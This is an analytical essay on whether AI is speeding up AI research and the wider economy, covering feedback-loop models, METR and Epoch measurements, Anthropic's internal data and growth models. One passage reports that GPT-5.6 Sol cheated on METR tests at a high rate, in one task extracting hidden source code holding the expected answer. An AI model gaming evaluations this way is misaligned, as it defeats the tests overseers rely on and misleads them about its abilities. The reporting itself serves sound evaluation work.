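In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by having a model make many attempts at a problem, checking the answers with software, and training the model on the ones that worked. Much of AI research also allows quick checks, since an AI agent can change a training program, run it and see whether it got faster. But in biology, checking a model's answer might require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

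The data limit may therefore narrow the feedback loop's effects without stopping it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. The loop requires only the narrow ones, so AI's ability to improve AI could grow at an accelerating rate while its ability in medicine or management grows more slowly.

Training time is a more direct obstacle. Chan and colleagues say that training a leading model can take three months or more. By their earlier calculation, efficiency would double about every two weeks if progress were ten times as fast. The best methods would become about 90 times as efficient during a three-month run, so the finished model would be badly out of date.

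Forethought replies that better algorithms also shorten training. If efficiency rises 90-fold, a company can train a model that used to take three months in about a day. It could instead train for the full three months and get a much better model, or choose something in between. It could also keep improving an existing model with further training rather than start again. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much these workarounds would help.

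### Picking the low apples

AI agents may also run out of improvements they can find. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. People pick more slowly but can reach every apple.

Suppose the robot can reach 40% of the apples on one tree and picks them all, while a person picks 40% of the apples at every height on an identical tree. Both trees have lost the same number of apples, but a second robot would find none within reach on the first tree, while on the second it could still pick 24% of the original crop. This is how one agent can be worth as much as one person even though two agents are worth less than two people.

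In this model, each new generation of AI produces a burst of progress that then levels off. A company should use agents first, because they are cheaper, and switch back to human researchers once the agents' returns fall to the human level. Agents could still improve themselves at an accelerating rate if there are enough easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty express this condition using a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For progress to accelerate, each doubling of the time horizon has to make agents good enough at research to produce more than one doubling in the next generation.

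METR (2026), the research organisation where both work, tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. From interviews with two leading contributors, METR estimated that each 1% improvement takes people about $2,500 worth of labour. This cost didn't seem to have risen much since early 2025. METR then had agents try to improve on a record from March 2026 and looked for the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people would have made as much progress as the agents. It ranged from nothing to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made significant ones before levelling off.

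The pattern fits the apple-picking model, though one competition can't show that it holds for AI research in general. NanoGPT is far smaller than any leading model. The experiment tested agents working alone, so it couldn't measure any benefit from people and agents working together. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* puts the total human effort on NanoGPT at about $250,000, which makes the agents' contribution look small. It also notes that METR did not test the newer Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. If later models can find much harder improvements, the plateau in this experiment is weak evidence of where their progress would level off.

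### Growth spurts

Feedback can also accelerate progress for a while and then fade. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think it likely, because AI will help with some parts of AI development more than others. As those parts improve, the parts it helps less make up more of the remaining cost.

Suppose training has two steps, and AI can improve only the one that uses 90% of the computing. Making that step ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency 5.3-fold. Its share of the computing then falls to 47%, so another tenfold improvement raises overall efficiency only 1.7-fold. However much AI improves that step, training can't become more than ten times as efficient as it was originally unless the other step improves too.

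Some parts of AI development can also improve only so far. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, engineers can at most double its efficiency. A few months of accelerating progress would therefore be weak evidence that the acceleration will last, especially if most of the gains came from parts that AI can test with few resources.

In the Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert raises similar doubts from practical experience. He agrees that AI models are becoming central to their own development, but expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He argues that agents are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's error on a test, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He thinks the last 1% to 3% of performance accounts for over 90% of the difficulty of the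 later stages of training. He recalls that during his PhD, enthusiasts expected software to automate the design of AI models, but it never changed his job.

Lambert doubts companies can make good use of thousands of agents at once. One researcher can direct three or four agents, but few researchers could come up with 300 useful tasks a day. This limit would matter less if AI systems set the tasks, though he expects them to have the same difficulty. He also thinks people will keep deciding who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing.

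These frictions are real, but they don't by themselves make progress linear. If an improvement would otherwise lead to 1.5 further improvements of the same size, losing a fifth of them still leaves 1.2, which is enough for acceleration. Lambert's forecast holds only if the losses grow as companies add agents and computing. He expects them to, but his evidence comes mainly from working with systems that people still supervise closely.

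### Experiments that could measure the limits

Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are the best way to improve a debate based on shaky data and assumptions. Testing each limit requires a different experiment.

| Possible limit | What to test or measure | Sign of a serious limit |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for experiments | Give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing | More labour helps little without more computing |
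| Scale | Test each new method in training runs of several sizes | The gains nearly vanish in small runs |
| Parallel work | Give larger and larger teams of agents the same problem for the same time | Extra agents mostly repeat work |
| Data | Train AI on tasks with automatic checks, then test it on tasks without them | The skills don't carry over |
| Training time | Record the length of training runs and the improvement in each new model | Runs stay long while the gains per model stop growing |
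| Easy gains | Compare progress per dollar for agents, people and mixed teams | Agents level off while people keep improving |
| Growth spurts | Record which parts of AI development speed up | The gains stay confined to a few parts |

Trammell suggests using NanoGPT for the test of parallel work. The test would need fairly little computing time, since a record run takes less than two minutes, although researchers have to average many runs to reduce noise. Tests on the largest models would be more relevant, but only the companies that train those models could run them.

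## Is AI progress speeding up now, and is AI the cause?

Few such experiments exist, so the best evidence on the feedback loop is the record of AI progress itself. Whether AI is improving faster is a separate question from whether AI's own work explains the speed-up. A company could double its pace by spending far more, without any help from AI. AI could also do most of the research without the pace increasing, if the research became harder.

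### A single bend in 2024

Most benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, cover too narrow a range to show a long trend, because early models score almost nothing and later models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, therefore combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each doubling of the computing used in training has added roughly the same number of points, so the index works like a logarithm. A steady gain in points per year corresponds to exponential growth, and a gain that increases each year corresponds to superexponential growth.

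In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Epoch links the acceleration to the reasoning models of 2024, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

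The rate has hardly changed since then. Epoch later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, using data up to September 2026. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. If the rate had kept rising by 90% every two years, it would have been close to 30 points a year by the spring of 2026.

A single lasting jump in the rate of progress would explain this record without continuing acceleration, as it would for the speed of computers in the twentieth century. One change, such as a new way of training models, is enough to cause a jump, but continuing acceleration needs a cause that keeps getting stronger, as a feedback loop might.

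METR's time horizons have doubled faster in recent years, but that doesn't necessarily mean progress is still accelerating. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days over the full record since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A one-time speed-up could produce the same pattern, because the longer windows include more of the slow period. For example, if the doubling time was 210 days until the end of 2023 and 90 days for the next two years, the average up to the end of 2025 would be 152 days counting from 2019, 111 days from 2023 and 90 days from 2024.

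Changing the metric can also create or remove a bend in the trend. The futurist Ramez Naam uses a rule of thumb from Epoch that five ECI points correspond to about one doubling of the time horizon. Going from 8 points a year to 15 would then shorten the doubling time from 7.5 months to 4. This is similar to the change from seven months to four in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, but the rule comes from comparing the two measures, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. If later doublings took only four points, and then three, a steady 15 points a year would make the time horizon grow superexponentially. This could happen if a model that can correct its own mistakes handles a two-month task almost as well as a one-month task.

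### The tests are running out

METR's time horizon can't show whether progress has sped up since early 2026, because METR has too few tasks long enough to test the best models. It has also often had to guess how long a person would need for its longest tasks. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the recent pace. For a later model, Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

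Cheating makes measurement even harder. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still found in November that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving quickly, but also getting harder to measure.

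### What METR found at Anthropic

The strongest evidence of a further speed-up comes partly from models that the public can't use. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal test scores, computing, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. By contrast, METR (2026) did the testing for its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in ten business days.

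Using AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but that the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

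That comparison period starts in March 2024, so the new speed-up would come on top of the one Epoch found. In a forum comment in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend in METR's graph at 29 points a year. If the two indexes are comparable, the rate rose from about 8 points a year to 15 in 2024 and 29 in late 2025. Two near-doublings within two years would look much more like continuing acceleration than a single break does.

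The second break is much less certain than the first. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Part of Anthropic's gain may have come from catching up with its competitors, which would raise its growth rate without speeding up progress at the frontier. METR also warns that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

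The scores could also include a one-time jump. Mythos belongs to a new class of larger models, and a trend line fitted across its release would make the jump look like a lasting rise in pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi grants that the public models alone are consistent with a one-time jump, but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. Including them raises the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9. In dprkay's redrawn graph, a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the data well. So Anthropic's own pace has probably risen, but it is far less clear that the whole field has sped up again since 2024.

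### More AI or more of everything?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If that estimate is right, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Better research would then have had to improve the models much more than twice as fast as before. In Cunningham and colleagues' figures, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency or training computing adds about 4.5 ECI points, so efficiency that triples every year adds about 7 points a year. Training computing has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which adds another 9 or 10. The sum is close to the 15 points a year that Epoch measured. If the total nearly doubled while computing grew at its old rate, everything else, including algorithms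 and data, would have to improve about three times as fast as before. This is a rough calculation, since it treats AECI points as ECI points.

According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration in AI progress. Companies can spend money on more experiments, staff and data as well as on training runs. The analysis doesn't establish how much of the acceleration came from AI.

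In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This growth could speed up without any single company growing faster than before. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Similarly, AI progress across the industry could seem to accelerate when a fast-improving company takes the lead.

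AI's contribution is also hard to separate from that of spending, because using more AI labour means spending more on computing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that went to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. An analyst could count this growth as either a larger budget or AI doing research. Separating the two would require a comparison with what the same computing would have achieved in experiments directed by people alone, and nobody has published one.

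Outsiders can't check METR's attribution either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic used its right to redact confidential information to remove most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell by how much.

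### What the companies report

AI companies have published several figures on how much of their work AI does. The table shows some from Anthropic.

| Measure | Figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | over 80% | Lines of code differ greatly in value |
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | It measures quantity rather than quality |
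| Output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, March 2026 | 4 times (median of 130 staff) | Staff guessed what they would have done without AI |
| Output with the best internal model, October 2026 | about 12 times | The figure comes from informal polls on Slack |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic used its own models to rate the work |

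The figures show that AI now does a great deal of work, but not how much this speeds up research. Anthropic itself says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a discussion of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa, a reader points out that if coding used to take half of engineers' time and the rest of their work has to keep pace, even instant coding would only double the amount of code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that engineers now write code they would previously have skipped. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors. The supervising engineer thought the job would have taken a person four years, so probably nobody would have done it without AI.

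METR considers the October polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and the way it framed them. Outside Anthropic, technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

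OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's definition, people still direct the work and set the priorities. Anthropic similarly reported that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of its research tasks but completed none autonomously.

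### Tests with a comparison

People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In an early 2025 trial, METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. Tasks took about 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The trial is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026, but it is a good reason to distrust the self-reports.

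AI does best in tests with a fixed goal. In one such test, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two researchers scored 23% after about a week, and the agents scored 97% after 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

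AI agents have done less well at research without a fixed score. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a general limit, but they fit the view that AI is better at carrying out research than at judging the quality of the results.

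That judgement may be improving. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, then asked models to propose the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred Opus 4.5's proposal to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Because Anthropic chose moments when researchers had gone wrong, the scores can show progress between models, but not that Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

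### Fifteen per cent against nine

Even if AI is speeding up research, the acceleration may not sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that for it to do so, each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

The threshold follows from two estimates. The first is an r of about 1, which means that doubling research effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency. The second is that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. For the loop to continue at full strength, those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

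They then estimated the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain from AI. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, or roughly 60% of the loop's threshold. Reaching it would have taken a gain of more than ninefold. The comparison isn't exact, since the staff were describing Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8.

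Two of the people who wrote the paper call its calibration "very loose" in a note for METR, and changing the inputs can reverse the result. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a 9% gain would already exceed it. If small-scale efficiency is what matters, r is about 0.4 and the threshold is nearly 40%. The figure of 4.5 points per doubling is also based on the assumption that better algorithms and more computing are interchangeable, which conflicts with the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that many algorithmic gains depend on scale.

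The 9% figure is no more reliable. Self-reports probably exaggerate the gain, and researchers' labour is only one input to research. By one estimate, salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has the same weight in research effort, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

However, the 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the first eight points brought no gain and the last eight brought all of it, the recent gain was about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

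The October polls are a crude check on this. Staff reported twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). A doubling amounts to 15% per point only if the new model is about five points better. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's models gain five points in about two months, so the reported gain probably fell short of the 15% threshold, even if the polls are accurate.

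### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Naam argues that the feedback would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' numbers can produce a similar range. If labour is a third of research effort, the feedback is about five times too weak with a fourfold gain and about ten times too weak with a twofold gain. But this depends on how much other inputs limit research, which is one of the least certain parts of the calculation.

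Naam's evidence on autonomy comes from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86% of the time. Their time horizon, measured here as the length of task they complete 80% of the time, was roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July was no better than the average. Epoch's rule of thumb would predict about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, with newer data from OpenAI and similar figures from Google, Naam put the horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's models and 9 minutes for Google's.

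The flat trend at OpenAI is a serious reason not to treat benchmark horizons as a guide to real research. METR's tasks have clear answers, and specialists can often do them up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. But the trend could stay flat even if OpenAI's models were improving, because researchers may give better models harder and vaguer tasks of the same length, which would hold down the success rate.

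AI could also speed up research a lot even if it can only work alone for short periods, because most of its help doesn't require autonomy. A researcher who corrects an agent every 20 minutes may still finish a week's work in two days. METR found that AI was accelerating Anthropic's research mainly through this kind of assistance. The records are much stronger evidence against the idea that AI could soon run the whole research loop alone than against a large speed-up.

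### Faster, but not yet self-sustaining

A feedback loop below the threshold for sustained acceleration can still double the pace of progress. Suppose each improvement leads to 0.6 further improvements of the same size, the strength implied by 9% against 15%. Those lead to another 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 improvements, counting the original. If people and computing keep growing steadily, progress can eventually be 2.5 times as fast as it would be without feedback. METR's twofold estimate and Cunningham's calibration can therefore both be right.

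Anthropic's test also measures speed rather than self-sustaining growth. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when capabilities improve twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In September 2026, Anthropic said it saw no sustained twofold acceleration. By early November, it was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's findings, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic has already crossed it. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them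 was low.

One company's deadline is not the only evidence that the loop is strengthening. AI's share of research work has risen quickly, and METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing or data would block further progress over the next 12 months. METR isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Decisive evidence would be progress that keeps speeding up while staff and computing stay fixed. Both have kept growing so far, so nobody has been able to observe the loop's effect separately.

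## Would faster AI progress speed up the rest of science and the economy?

An AI company can test a new training method within hours, but a drug company needs years to find out whether a new drug works. Faster AI research might therefore speed up medicine, or the economy as a whole, much less than it speeds up AI itself. Projections of AI's economic effects vary widely. According to Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, earlier published estimates have AI adding roughly 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, while its own extreme scenario has GDP 32% higher by 2030. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI is improving.

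### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They put the growth of human research effort at about 4% a year. For AI, they multiply three yearly growth rates: 4.5-fold for the computing used in training, threefold for algorithmic efficiency, and 2.5-fold for the computing used to run models. Rounding down, they conclude that AI's research effort grows at least 25-fold a year. This growth hardly affects the world's total research effort while AI does little of it, but once AI does as much as people do, the total soon grows about as fast as AI's contribution.

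"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes AI's research effort as growing more than 500 times faster than people's. That figure compares annual percentage increases, which are 2,400% for AI (25-fold growth) and about 4% for people. Counting doublings gives a smaller gap. AI's effort doubles about 4.6 times a year and human effort about once every 18 years, so AI's grows about 80 times as fast.

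MacAskill and Moorhouse then use the idea production function, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, both from Bloom and colleagues. A century of ordinary progress, at 1.25% a year, raises the level of technology about 3.5-fold. Fitting that into a decade requires research effort to rise roughly 1,000-fold, or double every year. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing once AI matches people, and AI doesn't accelerate its own progress. AI's research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. They calculate that this would bring more than 300 years' worth of progress.

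These exponents imply an r of only 0.3, so the argument doesn't depend on self-sustaining acceleration. Progress speeds up because the supply of AI research keeps growing, and it would slow down again if that growth stopped.

The argument assumes, as the simple models of AI improving AI do, that a tenfold gain in training efficiency is worth ten times as many researchers. But this assumption can be far off without undermining the argument, because research effort needs to grow only twofold a year, not fivefold or 25-fold. The argument depends much more on the premise that thinking can replace experiments, equipment and clinical trials.

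### How far can thinking replace experiments?

To allow for laboratories and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse treat thinking as 70% of research, roughly labour's share of US research spending. Thinking then has to grow 43% faster to produce the same progress. The correction is this small because their formula sets the elasticity of substitution between thinking and physical inputs at 1, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment.

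If the elasticity is below 1, physical inputs impose a ceiling. The table shows what happens if thinking is unlimited from the first day, physical inputs still grow by 4% a year, and their other figures stay the same.

| Elasticity between thinking and physical inputs | Years' worth of progress in the first decade |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 21 |
| 0.7 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 88 |
| 0.9 | about 240 |
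| 1 | no limit |

A century of progress in a decade therefore requires an elasticity slightly above 0.8, unless physical inputs also start to grow faster. Growiec and colleagues' estimate for researchers and research equipment, 0.7 to 0.8, would still give 45 to 88 years of progress in a decade. However, their estimate comes from US patents since 1968 and may not hold if AI makes cognitive labor extremely abundant.

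MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to expect physical limits to matter less. Researchers could replace some experiments with simulations and learn more from data they already have. It would also be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the most informative experiments. They estimate that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, produced in one year what would have taken experimental methods 80 years.

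Knowing a protein's shape is only one step towards a drug, though. In his talk *AI in Research & Development*, Benjamin Jones (2026) compares research to a hallway of closed doors, most of which lead to broom closets. GNoME, another DeepMind system, suggested about ten times as many stable materials as scientists already knew. In his comparison, these suggestions label many of the doors, but someone still has to make each material and find out whether it is useful.

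According to his earlier paper on AI in research, better machines speed up progress in the short run only in proportion to their share of research spending. As machines improve at a fixed set of tasks, that share falls, so each further improvement helps less.

Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time. Better predictions could prevent many failed drug trials, but they can't shorten a trial that must follow patients for five years. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention an alternative equation, suggested by Philip Trammell, in which each tenfold increase in research effort adds the same amount to the pace of progress. Under this equation, a ten-million-fold increase makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even if ideas don't get harder to find. They concede that their case then "no longer seems clear".

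MacAskill and Moorhouse's longer-term answer is that robots could build the laboratories and run the experiments. They estimate that companies make about 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If robots followed the same learning curve as solar panels, with costs falling 20% for each doubling of cumulative production, a 100,000-fold increase would make them about 97% cheaper. But technologies improve at very different rates, and if costs fell 10% per doubling, robots would become about 83% cheaper. People would have to build the first generations of robots, so MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this industrial expansion to start gradually.

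### Weak links

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that the average pace of progress matters, not the pace in the slowest field. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance enough to produce a century's worth of progress overall, even if drug development and particle physics stood still. In an opposing model, the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti assume that the slowest tasks hold back all the others. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to such bottlenecks.

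Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat output as the product of many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of 0.3. They call the slowest tasks weak links, as in a chain. If machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the share of those tasks in total costs and σ is the elasticity.

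Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. Automating all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth. Even if the automated work made up 95% of costs, output would be only about 3.6 times as large. These results depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With an elasticity of 0.75, automating cognitive work would make output 3.4 times as large.

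Computers, for example, have improved enormously, yet information technology has earned only about 3% to 4.5% of US income since the 1980s, according to the slides for Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). As computing became cheaper, most spending still went to other things.

The full model also contains a feedback loop. Machines take over a task once they can do it more cheaply than people, the extra output pays for more research, and the research improves the machines. Jones and Tonetti simulate two versions. In the first, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same task, as they have in US private business since 1950. In the second, the gap across the whole economy is 9.5 points, as it was in the computer industry.

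| Version | 2040 | 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation continues as in the past | output about 4% above its earlier trend | output 13% to 19% above trend |
| Every sector automates like the computer industry | growth of 10% to 13% a year | infinite income, unless some essential tasks always need people |

The ranges reflect how quickly the preliminary figures have changed. A February abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), put output 19% above trend in 2060, but the late March version put it 13% above. In the faster scenario, projected growth in 2040 rose from just under 10% in March to 13% in slides Jones presented in May.

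Jones and Tonetti acknowledge a weakness in the calibration. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks companies had automated and when, and they call the result a "heroic" measurement. It implies that machines did a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In the model, the United States would have lost 87% of its later TFP growth if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950.

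Even in the slow version, growth would eventually approach 19% a year, but it rises so slowly that it reaches only 2.5% by 2075. For about 75 years, the simulated path looks the same whether or not some tasks will always need people. The feedback loop in this version has a strength of 0.95, and a strength of 1 is enough for explosive growth with a growing population, so a small error in the calibration could change the long-run outcome completely.

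### When machines can do the last tasks

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models with far faster growth. In these models, machines substitute for people so well that the supply of labour no longer limits output. If machines can build more machines without human help, their number grows exponentially. If better designs also let each machine build more copies per year, growth becomes superexponential.

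Land and other natural resources would limit growth after full automation. If natural resources received 5% of income, growth would stay exponential but be far faster than today. Total factor productivity growth of 1% a year now sustains output growth of about 1.5% a year, and after full automation it would sustain 20%.

This result differs from Jones and Tonetti's because of the assumption that some essential tasks will need people for decades or forever. Their examples include calming a patient with dementia during a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. Weak links alone don't explain the difference, because growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines can do every task.

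Trammell and Korinek point out that if machines can do all work at any cost, rising wages will eventually make it profitable to use them. This is a good reason to expect faster growth eventually, but not by any particular date. They also find that automating research alone may not produce explosive growth. For example, AI could supply a century's worth of designs, but growth could still be limited by how fast people build and install them.

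Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that the last important tasks will be automated much sooner. It forecasts that robots will match a typical human worker around the end of this decade and that the economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI, so their historical pattern may be a poor guide.

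But the argument for such an early date relies mostly on benchmarks of cognitive work and assumes that physical work will follow. Charles Jones notes that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years to develop since the US defence agency DARPA's 2005 robot-car race. Driving is only one task, though, and current AI learns new skills more easily than those cars did. Even so, mastery of programming would be weak evidence about when robots will be able to do physical work such as rewiring a house.

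### Narrow acceleration

Acceleration could be narrow, limited to work that software can check automatically, such as mathematical proofs, computer code and small training runs. Broad acceleration would also reach work that requires a laboratory, a factory, a long wait or a person's judgement.

Narrow acceleration could be dramatic in its own fields and still hardly change living standards. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, if the tasks that software can check make up 10% of costs, infinite productivity at them raises output by less than 5%. But those tasks include much of AI research, so narrow acceleration might improve AI until it could do other work. A spectacular result in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of faster economic growth, though it may be an early sign of it.

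Mathematics is the clearest example so far. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by a model that it had not made public. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. A Lean check shows only that a proof establishes its formal statement, so mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement matches the claim in the paper and decide whether the result matters. So the number of manuscripts is no better a measure of discovery than the number of papers in other sciences.

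The economics blog Noahpinion predicts that AI will largely remove the delay between an experiment and the theory that explains it, and will let researchers draw on the literature of every field. It quotes OpenAI's account of a project in which thousands of AI agents studied how disabling particular genes affects cells in the mouse brain. People doing comparable analysis one gene at a time would have taken an estimated several months to a year. The agents used existing experimental data, and their proposed explanations still need to be tested in new experiments. If those experiments take two years, saving a year of analysis would shorten a three-year project by a third.

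### Discoveries and papers

It is often hard to tell how much AI contributed to a discovery. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped find a novel enzyme system. According to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* in The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Claude may still have contributed something important, but to measure the speed-up, we would need to know when the group would have reached the same result without it.

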